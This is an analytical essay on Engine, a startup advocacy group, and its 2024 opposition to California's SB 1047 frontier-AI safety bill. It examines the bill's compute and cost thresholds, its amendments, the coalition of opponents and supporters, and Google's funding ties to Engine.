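# Engine's opposition to California's SB 1047 on behalf of startups

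## What Engine is and what SB 1047 would have required

Engine is a Washington non-profit that represents technology startups in policy debates. In 2024 it opposed SB 1047, a California bill by State Senator Scott Wiener on the safety of the most expensive AI models. Engine argued that the bill would hurt startups it did not directly regulate. The Legislature passed the bill in late August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

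### Engine

Engine grew out of the fight over two online copyright bills that Congress abandoned in January 2012. It dates from 2011, when that fight was starting, although Engine's *2023 Annual Report* (2023) gives 2012 as the founding year. The name covers two legal entities: Engine Advocacy, which lobbies, and a foundation that does research. Together they had six staff at the start of 2024.

Engine directs most of its work at Congress. In 2023 it arranged 18 meetings between startups and federal lawmakers for an annual event called Congressional Startup Day, and it brought eight founders from four states to Washington to ask for a single national privacy law. Engine objected to what it calls a patchwork of differing state laws that a startup must follow at the same time. Its own research put a startup's spending on privacy compliance at $100,000 to more than $300,000, plus $15,000 to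 $60,000 for each additional state's rules. Engine compared those figures with the $55,000 a month that an average startup at the seed stage (the first round of outside investment) spends on everything. Each additional state law would therefore cost such a startup roughly eight days to a month of its total budget. These figures cover only privacy law, but Engine already had the patchwork argument when states turned to regulating AI.

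Startups pay no dues to belong to Engine's network, so its money comes from outside funders. Engine bases its claim to speak for startups on its contact with founders. It surveys its network, holds roundtables, and publishes a series of founder interviews, which in 2023 featured 33 companies and organisations in 19 states. It also helps founders write op-eds and letters to congressional committees. This work gives Engine plenty of first-hand accounts but not a representative sample, because the founders it hears from are those who agreed to talk to a policy group, and 33 profiles a year cover a very small share of American startups.

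### Which models the bill covered

The bill's full name was the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act. Most of its duties fell on the "developer" of a "covered model", so the definitions of those two terms mostly determine whom it applied to. The definitions below are from the text the Legislature passed, as given in LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB1047 Compare Versions* (2024).

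Until 2027, a model could become a covered model in two ways. A company could train a new model using more than 10^26 operations (steps of arithmetic) and at a cost above $100 million. The developer made its own reasonable estimate of that cost from average cloud-computing prices at the start of training. Or a company could fine-tune an existing covered model using at least 3 × 10^25 operations and at a cost above $10 million. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on additional data, which adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns inputs into outputs. For example, a startup might fine-tune a general model on legal contracts so that it drafts them better. Anyone who did the original training, or a fine-tune above those thresholds, was a developer.

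These numbers are very high. In a summary of the bill for clients that July, the law firm Foley & Lardner (2024) took the view that no model at the time was covered.

The bill used the term "covered model derivative" for a copy of a covered model that was unmodified, combined with other software, altered by means other than fine-tuning, or fine-tuned by less than the threshold amount. A startup that made or used a derivative was not a developer and had none of a developer's duties. However, the company that trained the original model had to take reasonable care over what derivatives might do, including those made by strangers. This matters most for open models, whose trained weights anyone can download and modify, because the developer cannot control a copy once someone else has downloaded it. (Engine and most sources from 2024 use the term "open source AI.") Engine's case against the bill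 was largely about how large developers would react to that responsibility.

The clause on fine-tuned copies counted a copy as a derivative if the fine-tuning used no more than 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. Read literally, that clause left out fine-tunes costing less than $10 million, which must include nearly every one a startup would attempt. They were neither covered models nor derivatives under it. This is probably a drafting error, because elsewhere the bill required developers to test for the risks of later modifications, including fine-tuning, with no minimum cost.

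### What a developer would have had to do

The bill's first duties would have applied before training started. The developer would have had to secure the model against theft and tampering, including by well-resourced attackers. It would also have had to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", which meant stopping the training run, the model and any derivatives. The model and its derivatives were covered only where the developer controlled them, so developers would not have needed a way to shut down downloaded copies of an open model.

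The developer would also have had to write a safety and security protocol covering the protections in place, a procedure for testing whether the model or its derivatives posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and the conditions for a shutdown. The protocol would have had to be detailed enough for a third party to check whether the company was following it. The developer would have had to put senior staff in charge of compliance, review the protocol every year and publish a redacted copy. The state attorney general could have requested the unredacted version.

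"Critical harm" was the bill's term for the outcomes it was meant to prevent:

- mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure;
- harm on the same scale from a model acting with little human oversight, in ways that would be a serious enough crime if a person did them;
- other harms of comparable severity.

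A harm did not count if the model had only supplied information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. It also did not count if a covered model was part of a larger piece of software and had not materially added to that software's ability to do damage.

After training a model, and before releasing it or using it for anything beyond training, evaluation and legal compliance, the developer would have had to assess whether it was reasonably capable of causing or materially enabling a critical harm. The developer would also have had to keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests, and take reasonable care to put safeguards in place and make the model's actions traceable to the model. If an unreasonable risk remained, the developer could not have released the model or put it to use.

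SB 1047 would have imposed recurring obligations on developers after they released a model. From 1 January 2026, a developer would have had to hire an independent auditor each year and publish a redacted version of the audit report. It would also have had to send the attorney general an annual statement of compliance signed by its chief technology officer or someone more senior, with the first due within 30 days of release. The developer would have had 72 hours after learning of a safety incident to report it to the attorney general. The bill defined a safety incident as stolen weights, a failure of controls, unauthorised use or a model acting without a user's request, if the event demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm.

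The attorney general would have enforced the bill through civil lawsuits. If a violation caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or created an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could reach 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and 30 percent for later violations. For a model at the $100 million threshold, those maximums would be $10 million and $30 million. A paperwork failure that endangered nobody could lead to a court order, but not to a penalty of this kind. When judging whether a developer had taken reasonable care, a court could compare the quality of its protocol with those of companies with comparably powerful models.

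One of the bill's enforcement clauses would have voided any contract term that shifted a developer's liability for a violation onto someone else in exchange for access to the developer's products. A large developer could not, for example, have used its terms of service to make a startup customer take on its liability.

The bill would also have required operators of large computing clusters to identify customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model. It would have protected employees from retaliation for reporting dangers to the state. It also proposed CalCompute, a public computing cluster to widen access for researchers and others who could not afford their own, but this part would take effect only if the Legislature later funded it.

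### How the bill changed on the way to the governor

Wiener introduced SB 1047 on 7 February 2024. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) lists twelve versions, ten of them amendments between introduction and final passage, which partly explains why people arguing about the bill that year were often describing different versions. The Senate passed it 32 to 1 on 21 May. In the Assembly, the privacy committee took it up on 18 June and rewrote much of it, and the judiciary committee approved it on 2 July, according to Foley & Lardner. The version printed the next day, the July text, remained the working draft until 19 August and was the one Engine had when it wrote its letter of opposition on 6 August.

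The table compares that text with an early version and the final one. The spring column follows the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), an analysis for a 2 April hearing. Most of the July column comes from the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), which describes the June amendments, about two weeks before the July printing.

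| | Spring 2024 (20 March text) | July text | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute and cost | More than 10^26 operations, or similar expected performance; no cost threshold | More than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million | Same as July |
| Fine-tuning threshold | None | 3 × 10^25 operations; no cost threshold | 3 × 10^25 operations and more than $10 million |
| Standard of care | "Reasonably exclude the possibility" of a hazardous capability | Reasonable assurance against unreasonable risk | Reasonable care |
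| Regulator | Frontier Model Division in the Department of Technology | Frontier Model Division under a five-member board | Government Operations Agency, with a nine-member board approving its rules |
| Power to change thresholds | None listed | Both compute thresholds, from 2027 | Both compute thresholds, from 2027 |
| Criminal penalties | Perjury, for a false safety determination | Perjury, for false statements to the regulator | None |
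| Determination before training | Yes | No | No |

The spring version of the bill was by far the harshest on anyone planning to train a model. Before starting, the developer had to decide whether it could rule out a hazardous capability, allowing for a margin of safety and for what others might later do to the model, and certify that decision under penalty of perjury. A developer that could not rule one out could train the model only if it had a shutdown capability and other safeguards in place and no unreasonable risk remained. The coverage was also vaguer, because a model that was cheap to train could fall under the bill if it performed about as well as an expensive one.

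Amendments later in the spring softened the wording to "reasonable assurance". They also set the first threshold for fine-tuning, at 25 percent of the computing power used to train the original model, as MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal* reported. For a base model at the bill's 10^26 threshold, that was 2.5 × 10^25 operations, close to the fixed figure that replaced it in June. But for a larger base model of 10^27 operations, the percentage rule would have set the fine-tuning threshold at 2.5 × 10^26, more than eight times the fixed figure.

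The June amendments also removed the determination before training, by then called the "limited duty exemption". From then on, the bill required a developer to have a protocol before training and a risk assessment before release.

The Assembly privacy committee, by then impatient with the bill's critics, described the requirements in its analysis as "not onerous" and stressed that they applied only to models costing over $100 million to train, a figure no regulator could change. This was right about new models but less complete about fine-tuning, because the July text set no dollar figure for fine-tunes and let the Frontier Model Division reset the compute threshold every year from 2027. The Division could in principle have lowered that threshold so far that a startup fine-tuning someone else's covered model could have become a developer itself. A very low threshold seems unlikely, since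 the Division's instructions were to target the models posing the greatest risk, but the text did not rule it out.

On 15 August, Wiener announced amendments that closed this gap with the $10 million minimum. At the prices implied by the bill's main threshold ($100 million for 10^26 operations), a fine-tune of 3 × 10^25 operations would cost about $30 million, so the new minimum changed little at first. It would help startups if computing got cheaper or the state lowered the compute threshold. *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, a summary from the bill's supporters, also clarifies that a company fine-tuning an open model would count only its own computing toward the threshold, not any fine-tuning done before the model's release.

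The same amendments abolished the Frontier Model Division and transferred some of its functions to the Government Operations Agency. They also replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care", which Campus Technology's *California AI Regulation Bill Advances to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024) described as a well-established common law standard. Courts have long applied it in negligence cases. The amendments also removed criminal penalties for false statements, which had been narrower than some opponents claimed. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* pointed out that a perjury conviction in California requires that the person knew the statement was false, so an honest misjudgement about a model's dangers would not have qualified.

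The Assembly passed the bill on 28 August by 48 votes to 16, according to the final tally in the California State Assembly's *Assembly Journal* (2024). Press reports gave an earlier count. The Senate agreed to the Assembly's changes the next day by 30 votes to 9. The bill went to Newsom on 9 September. He vetoed it on 29 September, and the Legislature did not override the veto.

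## How Engine said the bill would harm startups

Engine (2024) set out its main case against SB 1047 in a 6 August letter to Wiener, signed by its policy director, Nathan Lindfors. Engine had followed the bill since the Senate committees took it up in the spring, and cited its 5 April newsletter as an example. It acknowledged that amendments had improved the bill but still asked Wiener's colleagues to vote against it.

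Engine argued that the bill would harm startups through its effect on the developers they depend on. It accepted Wiener's statement that the bill, if already in force, would apply only to "a very small handful" of developers. But it argued that if liability made companies less willing to train large models or release their weights, startups would have fewer models to choose from, including fewer open ones. Startups would then pay more or settle for worse models, whether they built their own, fine-tuned an open one or rented access to a closed one.

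Engine had made this kind of argument before. In March, its *Openness in AI beneficial for startups, innovation* also objected to a Nebraska proposal to tax digital advertising, because a tax aimed at large technology companies would raise the prices startups pay for ads. A company can pass on a tax simply by adding it to its prices. The argument that SB 1047 would raise startups' costs depends on more steps, all of which must hold.

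### Would liability have stopped companies training models?

Engine first complained that developers had to certify a model's safety before training it, and so before they could test it. It called this "guesswork at best or disingenuous at worst". The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection had also found the requirement confusing, and removed it in its June amendments, nearly seven weeks before Engine wrote. The objection was a good one to the spring version of the bill, and the California Chamber of Commerce had described the same catch-22.

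So Engine was objecting to a provision that was no longer in the bill. The letter also used the bill's title from the spring, which ended in "Systems Act" instead of "Models Act". But Engine had seen at least some of the June amendments, because the letter discusses the regulator's power to adjust the thresholds, which those amendments added. Engine most likely updated part of an older argument and missed the rest. Engine's *State Policy Update*, a blog post from the same week, repeated the claim that developers would have to assess risks before training.

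A weaker form of the objection still holds. Before training, a developer still had to write a protocol that gave "reasonable assurance" that it would not produce a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm, even though the model did not exist yet. But the June amendments kept a provision that reasonable assurance did not mean certainty, and they placed the risk assessment after training. The developer's first certification was due within 30 days after release, when it would have had test results to rely on.

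Three days after the letter, Engine's *Startup News Digest 08/09/24* (2024) said the bill would create a "broad preclearance regulatory system". Preclearance normally means that an official must approve something before it can go ahead. Neither the June amendments nor the final text gave a state agency that power over models. The closest provision, in the June amendments, would have required a certificate from an accredited private auditor before release, starting in 2028. The final text required a yearly audit instead.

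It is harder to judge how much the remaining duties would have deterred companies. The law firm Orrick (2024) described them in July as "substantial compliance obligations". The Assembly privacy committee replied to critics that the risk assessments broadly matched what the large developers already claimed to do. Both could be true, since a legal duty costs more to meet than a voluntary promise to do the same thing. Engine did not estimate the cost of compliance or name a developer that would have stopped training models because of it.

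Engine warned of "regulatory moats", rules that protect established companies because newcomers find them harder to meet. A company training its first covered model would have had to pay for a new compliance programme, while OpenAI or Google could spread that cost over many models. But the newcomer would already be spending over $100 million on computing for that one model. Engine puts an average seed-stage startup's total spending at $55,000 a month, and at that rate $100 million would last about 150 years. Companies below the threshold would have had no compliance costs, a small advantage over the large developers.

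Engine also thought developers might leave California. But the bill defined developers by what they trained and did not mention where they were based, so a company that moved its headquarters out of the state might still have had to comply.

### Open models

Engine had a stronger argument about open models. In March, Engine (2024) had explained the value of these models to startups in comments to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a federal agency that was studying whether to restrict them. Computing power is the largest cost in developing AI, and Engine cited an estimate from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz that some AI startups spend more than 80 percent of the capital they raise on it. A startup that begins with an open model avoids most of that expense and can spend its money on what makes its product different.

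Engine expected open models to cut costs by "orders of magnitude". It based this on open source software, which made starting a software company far cheaper, rather than on any measurement of AI startups. The basic point hardly needs measuring, though, because a startup with a few million dollars can download a large model for free but cannot afford to train one from scratch.

SB 1047 could have threatened this supply because the original developer would have remained responsible for derivatives, including copies that others had fine-tuned with up to 3 × 10^25 operations. That limit is nearly a third of the computing used to train a model just over the main threshold.

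The Assembly privacy committee doubted that any developer could guarantee a model's safety across that range. It pointed to leaked figures suggesting that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens (the word fragments that language models process). OpenAI's guidance said that a model's behaviour starts to change after fine-tuning on 50 to 100 examples, which the committee put at roughly 200,000 tokens, or about one 65-millionth of the original training data. If so little can change how a model behaves, a developer cannot test for everything that someone might do with a third of the original computing. The committee's answer was to let the regulator revise the fine-tuning threshold from 2027, but the problem would have stayed in the bill until then. Although the committee called the bill's requirements "not onerous", it described this problem more precisely than Engine did.

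Wiener replied that developers would not be responsible if someone turned an open model into what was effectively a different one, according to MLex's *Controversial California AI safety bill* (2024). This is correct only for very large changes, because responsibility would have shifted to the person doing the fine-tuning only above the threshold. A stranger who spent a few thousand dollars removing a model's safeguards would have been far below that threshold, so the original developer would still have had to anticipate that kind of change when it tested the model and chose its safeguards.

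This duty would have been harder to meet for an open model than for a closed one. The developer of a closed model can watch how customers use it, block a fine-tuning job or cancel an account, while the developer of an open model has to do all its safety work before release. The final text gave the open developer some protection. It required only reasonable care, and it counted a harm only if the developer's own creation, storage, use or release of the model had caused or materially enabled it. A court might well have decided that a developer that tested for cheap modifications and published its results had taken reasonable care. But no court had applied the standard to open weights, and a company giving a model away has little reason to risk being the first one sued.

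In 2024 this worry was about future models. The privacy committee estimated that the most advanced models of the time were trained with about a tenth of the computing threshold. Meta released its largest open model that year, Llama 3.1 405B, two weeks before Engine's letter, and reported using 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train it, or 38 percent of the threshold. The bill would not have covered any open model startups were using then, and Meta could have trained a model with two and a half times as much computing and still been exempt.

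The concern about later models was still reasonable, because few companies can afford to train a large model and then give it away. Critics were thinking mainly of Meta, according to Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models*, which reported from an event where Wiener faced a sceptical audience of startup founders and investors. If Meta alone had kept its next model closed, startups would have lost one of their main suppliers, so this step in Engine's argument does not depend on the bill deterring the whole industry.

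Wiener told the same audience that he supported open source, but the bill was meant to stop open releases of models that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or comparable damage. Whether that would be good or bad depends on how likely such models are. Engine called the harms "unlikely" in its August newsletter. In March it had acknowledged that some national security experts feared misuse of open models, but argued that US restrictions would not help because other countries would keep releasing them. This is a serious argument about whether the bill would have worked, though it is weaker if the best open models come from American companies.

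### What startups would have paid

The last step of the argument, that fewer models would mean higher costs, is plausible for startups that fine-tune. If the best open model is a year older than it would otherwise have been, these startups must accept a weaker product or pay for access to a closed model.

The bill's effect on startups that already rent closed models depends on how many developers would have dropped out of the market. Engine argued that these startups benefit when developers compete on price and quality, which is true, but it offered no evidence that the bill would have reduced the number of competitors. The June version of the bill offered these startups some help. It required developers selling access to a covered model to publish a uniform price schedule, and it banned anticompetitive conduct in setting prices or access. The final text did not include that section.

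Engine wrote in a blog post that the bill would impose "significant regulatory hurdles" on startups using existing open models, which blurred the difference between direct regulation and indirect effects. The bill placed no duties on startups below the fine-tuning threshold, so any harm to them would have come through the decisions of companies like Meta.

### Would cheaper computing have brought startups under the bill?

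Engine did not think the thresholds would protect startups for long, because models would improve and computing would get cheaper. A level of computing power that only the largest companies could reach in 2024 might be within a startup's budget a few years later. This argument is stronger against a threshold based only on computing power than against SB 1047, which covered a new model only if it also exceeded a cost threshold.

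If a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, a training run of 10^26 operations takes 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds, or about 69 million chip-hours. At $2 an hour the run costs $139 million, so a model trained with slightly more computing would be covered by the bill. At $1 an hour the same run costs $69 million, and the model would not be covered. The cutoff is $1.44 an hour, where the run costs $100 million. Faster chips have the same effect as cheaper ones because they reduce the number of hours.

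The table extends the example to a fine-tune of 3 × 10^25 operations, which takes about 21 million chip-hours. It assumes the model being fine-tuned is itself a covered model.

| Price per chip-hour | Cost of training run | Over $100 million? | Cost of fine-tune | Above July fine-tuning threshold? | Above final fine-tuning threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2.00 | $139 million | Yes | $42 million | Yes | Yes |
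| $1.00 | $69 million | No | $21 million | Yes | Yes |
| $0.40 | $28 million | No | $8 million | Yes | No |

Cheaper computing would therefore have taken training runs for new models out of the bill, the opposite of what Engine claimed. Supporters had noticed this and saw it as a weakness. When the cost condition first appeared, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, called it a big change that severely weakened the bill. The Assembly privacy committee warned that if the cost of a training run of 10^26 operations fell below $100 million and such models proved dangerous, the Legislature might have to pass a new law to cover them.

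Engine added that inflation would not track improvements in computing. The bill would have adjusted its dollar amounts for inflation every year from 2026, using California's consumer price index. The $100 million would have kept its general purchasing power while buying more and more computing.

Engine's argument was valid for fine-tuning under the July text, which had no dollar minimum, so falling prices would have let smaller companies afford a fine-tune above the threshold. Even at 40 cents an hour, such a fine-tune would still have cost $8 million, far more than most startups could spend on one project. Wiener resolved the problem nine days after Engine's letter by announcing a $10 million minimum.

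A startup could still have come under the bill by growing. One that spent 80 percent of its capital on computing, the proportion Engine cited to the NTIA, would have needed to raise $125 million and spend its whole computing budget on a single model. Some AI startups raise far more than that. They are young and funded by investors, but they have little in common with the seed-stage companies whose budgets Engine used in its work on privacy law.

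### Moving the thresholds up or down

Engine also objected that regulators could change the thresholds, and it described two ways this might go wrong. In the first, regulators would keep raising the thresholds to keep up with the most advanced models, "like chips export controls", and the law would cover more companies over time. But raising a threshold exempts models. The law would cover more companies only if their training runs grew faster than the threshold, and in that case it would have covered even more if the threshold had stayed the same.

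The second possibility was that policymakers would lower the threshold because developers could do more with less computing. Engine compared this to the federal income tax, which reached more people over time. The idea was plausible, since the privacy committee thought that a model trained with 10^25 operations might one day be capable of critical harm, and noted that the European Union already used that figure as a threshold.

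For new models, however, the regulator could change only the computing threshold, not the $100 million cost threshold. In the example above, at $2 an hour, $100 million buys 7.2 × 10^25 operations. Lowering the computing threshold from 10^26 could therefore have added only models between those two amounts of computing, and every company affected would still have been spending more than $100 million on a model.

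Fine-tuning was again the exception until the August amendments. The supporters' *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* stressed that the new $10 million minimum was permanent and that no agency could change it. Mowshowitz, in *Guide to SB 1047*, told companies below both dollar thresholds that the bill did not apply to them, apart from some whistleblower protections, and that only another law could change this. A later Legislature could have passed one, but that is true of any law with a size limit, including the kinds Engine preferred.

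### The patchwork and the alternatives

Engine's last objection was that SB 1047 would be a significant step toward a patchwork of state AI laws. In its blog post, Engine counted more than 200 state AI bills introduced in January 2024 alone, and more than 400 active by February. Colorado passed a law in May on AI systems used in areas such as employment, education and healthcare. If other states wrote their own versions, Engine expected that startups would have to produce slightly different documents for each, at a "marginal, but meaningful" cost.

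This does not fit SB 1047 well, though it fairly describes what laws like Colorado's could do to a small company. A startup below the thresholds would have had no documents to produce for California, or for other states that copied the bill with the same thresholds. The state laws that Engine listed dealt with matters such as hiring, chatbots and political advertising, and none regulated the training of very large models. A patchwork of laws on such training would have burdened the large developers first, and startups only if those developers passed on the cost. According to MultiState's *California Committee Advances Major AI Legislation But with Changes*, Wiener agreed that a federal law would be better but argued that the state had to act while Congress did nothing.

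In place of SB 1047, Engine's letter recommended regulating "problematic outputs or high-risk applications". But in the same week, Engine criticised Colorado's law, which regulates high-risk applications, for imposing compliance costs on startups. Rules on applications would also affect startups more directly than SB 1047 would have, because startups mostly build applications. Engine also objected to AB 2930, a California bill on discrimination by automated decision tools, because discrimination was already illegal. Its comments to the NTIA suggest it would have accepted agencies enforcing existing laws against people who misuse AI. That would spare startups new paperwork but do little about the harms SB 1047 targeted, since prosecuting someone after a mass-casualty attack does not prevent the attack.

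Engine liked only one part of the bill, the proposed public computing cluster called CalCompute. It thought the state should pursue the idea through SB 893, a separate bill that had already passed the Senate and would create a California Artificial Intelligence Research Hub. Engine expected the hub to expand public computing, widen access to data and train more people in AI, without imposing SB 1047's duties on developers.

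This was consistent with Engine's view that computing is the main barrier for AI startups, which would have lost little that was certain by giving up CalCompute. Wiener had presented the cluster as a way for startups to help develop large models. Under the final text, a 14-member consortium would recommend who could use it. The members were to include university, labour and public-interest representatives, but the bill did not reserve a seat for startups.

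## Engine's allies, its funders and the joint letter to Newsom

Engine still opposed SB 1047 after the August amendments. On 28 August, the day the Assembly passed the bill, Engine and seven other groups released a letter asking Newsom to veto it, according to Chamber of Progress' *Tech Coalition Urges Newsom to Veto AI Bill* (2024). The other signers included two technology trade groups, Chamber of Progress and NetChoice. The Bay Area Council and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group, which represent employers in and around San Francisco, also signed. So did the R Street Institute and TechFreedom, think tanks that usually favour light regulation, and Context Fund, which had published its own analysis of the bill.

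### The joint letter

In the full letter, which NetChoice (2024) published, the signers credited the bill's supporters with amending it in good faith but argued that it still regulated model development when it should have targeted people who misuse models. Engine's own letter of 6 August had made much the same point.

The signers also called the harms in the bill "entirely theoretical", because nobody had used a foundation model (a large general-purpose model) to cause mass casualties. That was true, but the bill covered models trained with roughly ten times as much computing power as any that existed, so the safety record of weaker models was limited evidence. They cited research concluding that language models cannot learn new skills independently and so pose no existential threat. Even if that is right, it concerns models acting on their own. The signers had just quoted the bill's reference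 to creating or using a weapon, which a person could do with a model's help. Engine's newsletter had made the more defensible claim that the harms were "unlikely".

Two of the joint letter's arguments did not appear in Engine's own letter. First, the signers drew a comparison with Europe, where they thought regulation had held back the technology sector. They said some of the bill's requirements went further than the EU's AI Act, but did not say which. Second, they argued that developers could not work out whether the bill applied to them, because it depended on the "average market prices of cloud compute". Large customers negotiate prices and discounts, so the signers thought an average would be difficult or impossible to find.

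The difficulty is real, but the final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), required only a reasonable estimate from the developer, not an exact figure. A developer could have collected published prices and quotes from several cloud companies and kept a record of its calculation. The attorney general might have disputed a careless estimate in court. But the signers were wrong to suggest that this left developers at the mercy of a regulator, because the state agency could reset only the computing threshold, not prices.

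The uncertainty would also have mattered only for models close to the $100 million line. In the earlier example, a training run just over 10^26 operations takes about 69 million chip-hours. If estimates of the market price ranged from $2 to $3 an hour, the run would cost between $139 million and $208 million, and the developer would know that the bill applied. If they ranged from $1.20 to $1.80, the run would cost between $83 million and $125 million, and the developer would have to decide whether to comply with a law that might not cover it. That would be awkward, but a seed-stage startup would never be in that position. The cost test could only take models out of the bill, so removing it would have made the rule clearer but extended it to more companies.

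The signers' claim that the Legislature had reduced CalCompute to a "mere feasibility study" was better supported. The final bill called for a consortium to design a framework for the cluster and report to the Legislature by 1 January 2026, and even that depended on future funding.

Engine had spent the month arguing that the bill would harm startups by reducing the supply of models. The joint letter it signed left out this argument, which was Engine's strongest. The letter was mostly about developers and California's economy, and it did not contain the word "startup" or mention open models or the patchwork of state laws. The omission does not mean Engine had dropped the argument, because joint letters tend to contain only what every signer can accept.

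### Other opponents

The National Venture Capital Association (NVCA 2024) wrote to the Assembly Appropriations Committee on 6 August, the same day Engine wrote to Wiener. Its letter was also out of date, quoting the "reasonably exclude the possibility" standard from the spring and still placing the proposed regulator in the Department of Technology. The shared date is probably not significant, because the committee was about to decide whether the bill would advance.

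NVCA wrote that more than 4,200 AI startups in California had raised $159 billion since 2020. That averages about $38 million each over more than four years, and a few very large companies almost certainly pull the average up. A startup that spent that entire amount on one training run would still have been far below the bill's threshold. NVCA nevertheless warned that compliance would have an "outsized impact" on small teams, implying that the bill applied to them directly, whereas Engine's letter was more careful on this point.

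The California Chamber of Commerce led a coalition of trade associations against the bill. In June, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quoted its complaint that the bill regulated AI technology "as opposed to its high-risk applications" and would "inevitably" discourage "economic and technological innovation". NVCA's August letter made the same complaint in nearly the same words. One group may have borrowed from the other, or both may have used the same talking points.

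After the August amendments, the coalition made an argument very close to Engine's. In the California Chamber of Commerce's *Floor Alert* (2024), it told legislators that the bill's effects would "flow downstream" to startups, which would lose the chance to build on the newest models. But the coalition also complained that the bill ignored cheaper models that might be just as dangerous. Covering those models would mean regulating smaller developers, which Engine feared the state would eventually do.

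The table shows which of Engine's main arguments appeared in the other groups' letters and in the Chamber's alert.

| | Fewer open models | Patchwork of laws | Regulate uses or misuse instead | Companies would leave California |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engine, 6 August | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| NVCA, 6 August | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| California Chamber of Commerce, late August | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
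| Joint letter, 28 August | No | No | Yes | No |

Investors started campaigning two months before Engine wrote its letter. In *California’s Senate Bill 1047*, a 6 June podcast from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, Midha and Harris (2024) urged the technology industry to read the bill and "spread the word". Goldman (2024) reports in *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate* that the firm later published an open letter warning of a "downstream chilling effect" on investment and small businesses.

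Wiener responded that the attorney general could sue only if a developer neglected its safety duties and a catastrophe followed. He understated the bill's reach, because the June amendments also allowed lawsuits over an imminent threat to public safety.

Y Combinator, which funds and trains new startups, wrote its own letter in June. About 140 founders of AI startups signed it, according to Axios' *California's AI safety squeeze*. The letter warned that California could lose its AI talent and claimed that developers could go to jail for failing to anticipate misuse, although the bill's perjury provision applied only to people who knowingly lied. The letter is better evidence of what founders thought than Engine's letter, which only Engine's policy director signed, but founders who sign a letter from their investor are not a random sample of founders.

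Google and Meta also opposed the bill. Google told lawmakers the bill would make California one of the world's "least favorable jurisdictions" for AI, according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill*. Meta deputy chief privacy officer Rob Sherman wrote to Wiener in June that it would discourage the release of open models like Meta's Llama.

Engine had not named a developer that would hold back its models, and Meta's letter partly fills that gap. But Meta had a strong incentive to exaggerate while the Legislature was still negotiating, and it wrote before the August amendments changed the standard to reasonable care.

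The Markup also interviewed Ion Stoica, a Berkeley professor and co-founder of the AI company Databricks, who predicted that if the bill passed, foreign open models, probably Chinese, would overtake American ones within a year. Newsom vetoed the bill, so it is not the reason the best open models are now Chinese.

The joint letter proves that Engine coordinated with its seven co-signers. The evidence shows only that it agreed with NVCA, Y Combinator, Andreessen Horowitz, Google and Meta. In March, Engine had cited Andreessen Horowitz's estimate of computing costs, but that does not show that the two worked together. Anyone who read the bill's rules on derivatives could have seen the problem for open models, as the Assembly privacy committee did while supporting the bill.

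### Startups that supported the bill

The privacy committee listed 19 organisations as opponents for its hearing on 18 June. Engine was not among them, and its letter of opposition came seven weeks after the hearing. The list included two of Engine's later co-signers, Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group, and groups with no obvious connection to AI, such as the California Land Title Association.

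The committee's list of 39 supporters includes about a dozen companies, several of them AI startups. The companies include Elicit, which makes a research tool for scientific papers, Depict.ai, which makes software for online shops, and Gladstone AI, which advises on AI risks. The list also includes two venture capital firms, Lionheart Ventures and Mythos Ventures. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors, told the committee that the bill would help academics and startups compete on more equal terms.

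Far more founders signed Y Combinator's letter than registered in support of the bill, and some of the supporting companies had a professional interest in AI safety. Still, startups disagreed about the bill, and a group that speaks for "startups" as a whole was representing one side. Engine did not publish a survey of its network on SB 1047 to show how large that side was.

### Who funds Engine

Engine depends on outside funders, including Google. Google's *Trade Associations and Membership Organizations*, a 2025 list of the groups that receive the most substantial contributions from its US policy team, includes Engine Advocacy. Five of Engine's seven co-signers are also on the list: Chamber of Progress, NetChoice, the R Street Institute, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and TechFreedom. The other two, the Bay Area Council and Context Fund, are not.

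The 2025 list does not prove that Google funded any of these groups in 2024. But Google also disclosed funding Engine every year from 2013 to 2018, so it likely funded Engine in 2024 too. The list gives no amounts, and its hundreds of names include groups that disagree on many issues, such as the American Civil Liberties Union and the Federalist Society.

Google says on its *Transparency* web page, updated in February 2026, that supporting a group does not mean endorsing its whole agenda, but this does not address whether the money affects the group's views. Google also bars these groups from using its money for "political expenditures", a term that usually refers to elections and may not cover lobbying on a bill. Chamber of Progress says that its corporate partners have no vote or veto over its positions.

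### The accusation that Engine fronts for Google

*The Lobbyist in the Garage*, released in May 2018 by the watchdog group Campaign for Accountability, makes the most detailed case against Engine's independence. It calls Engine "little more than a creation" of Google. Its main evidence is a November 2011 email invitation to a launch party, which described Derek Slater, a Google policy manager, as starting the organisation and gave another Google employee's work address for replies. Former Google employees had founded Engine, and in 2013 Google bought the startup incubator that had shared an office with Engine and paid one of Engine's staff.

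The report's financial evidence is weaker. Engine's two entities received $4.4 million in contributions between 2013 and 2015, but the Campaign could not tell how much came from Google. Engine Advocacy transferred $1.8 million to the research foundation in those years. If the total counts that money twice, outside donors gave $2.6 million.

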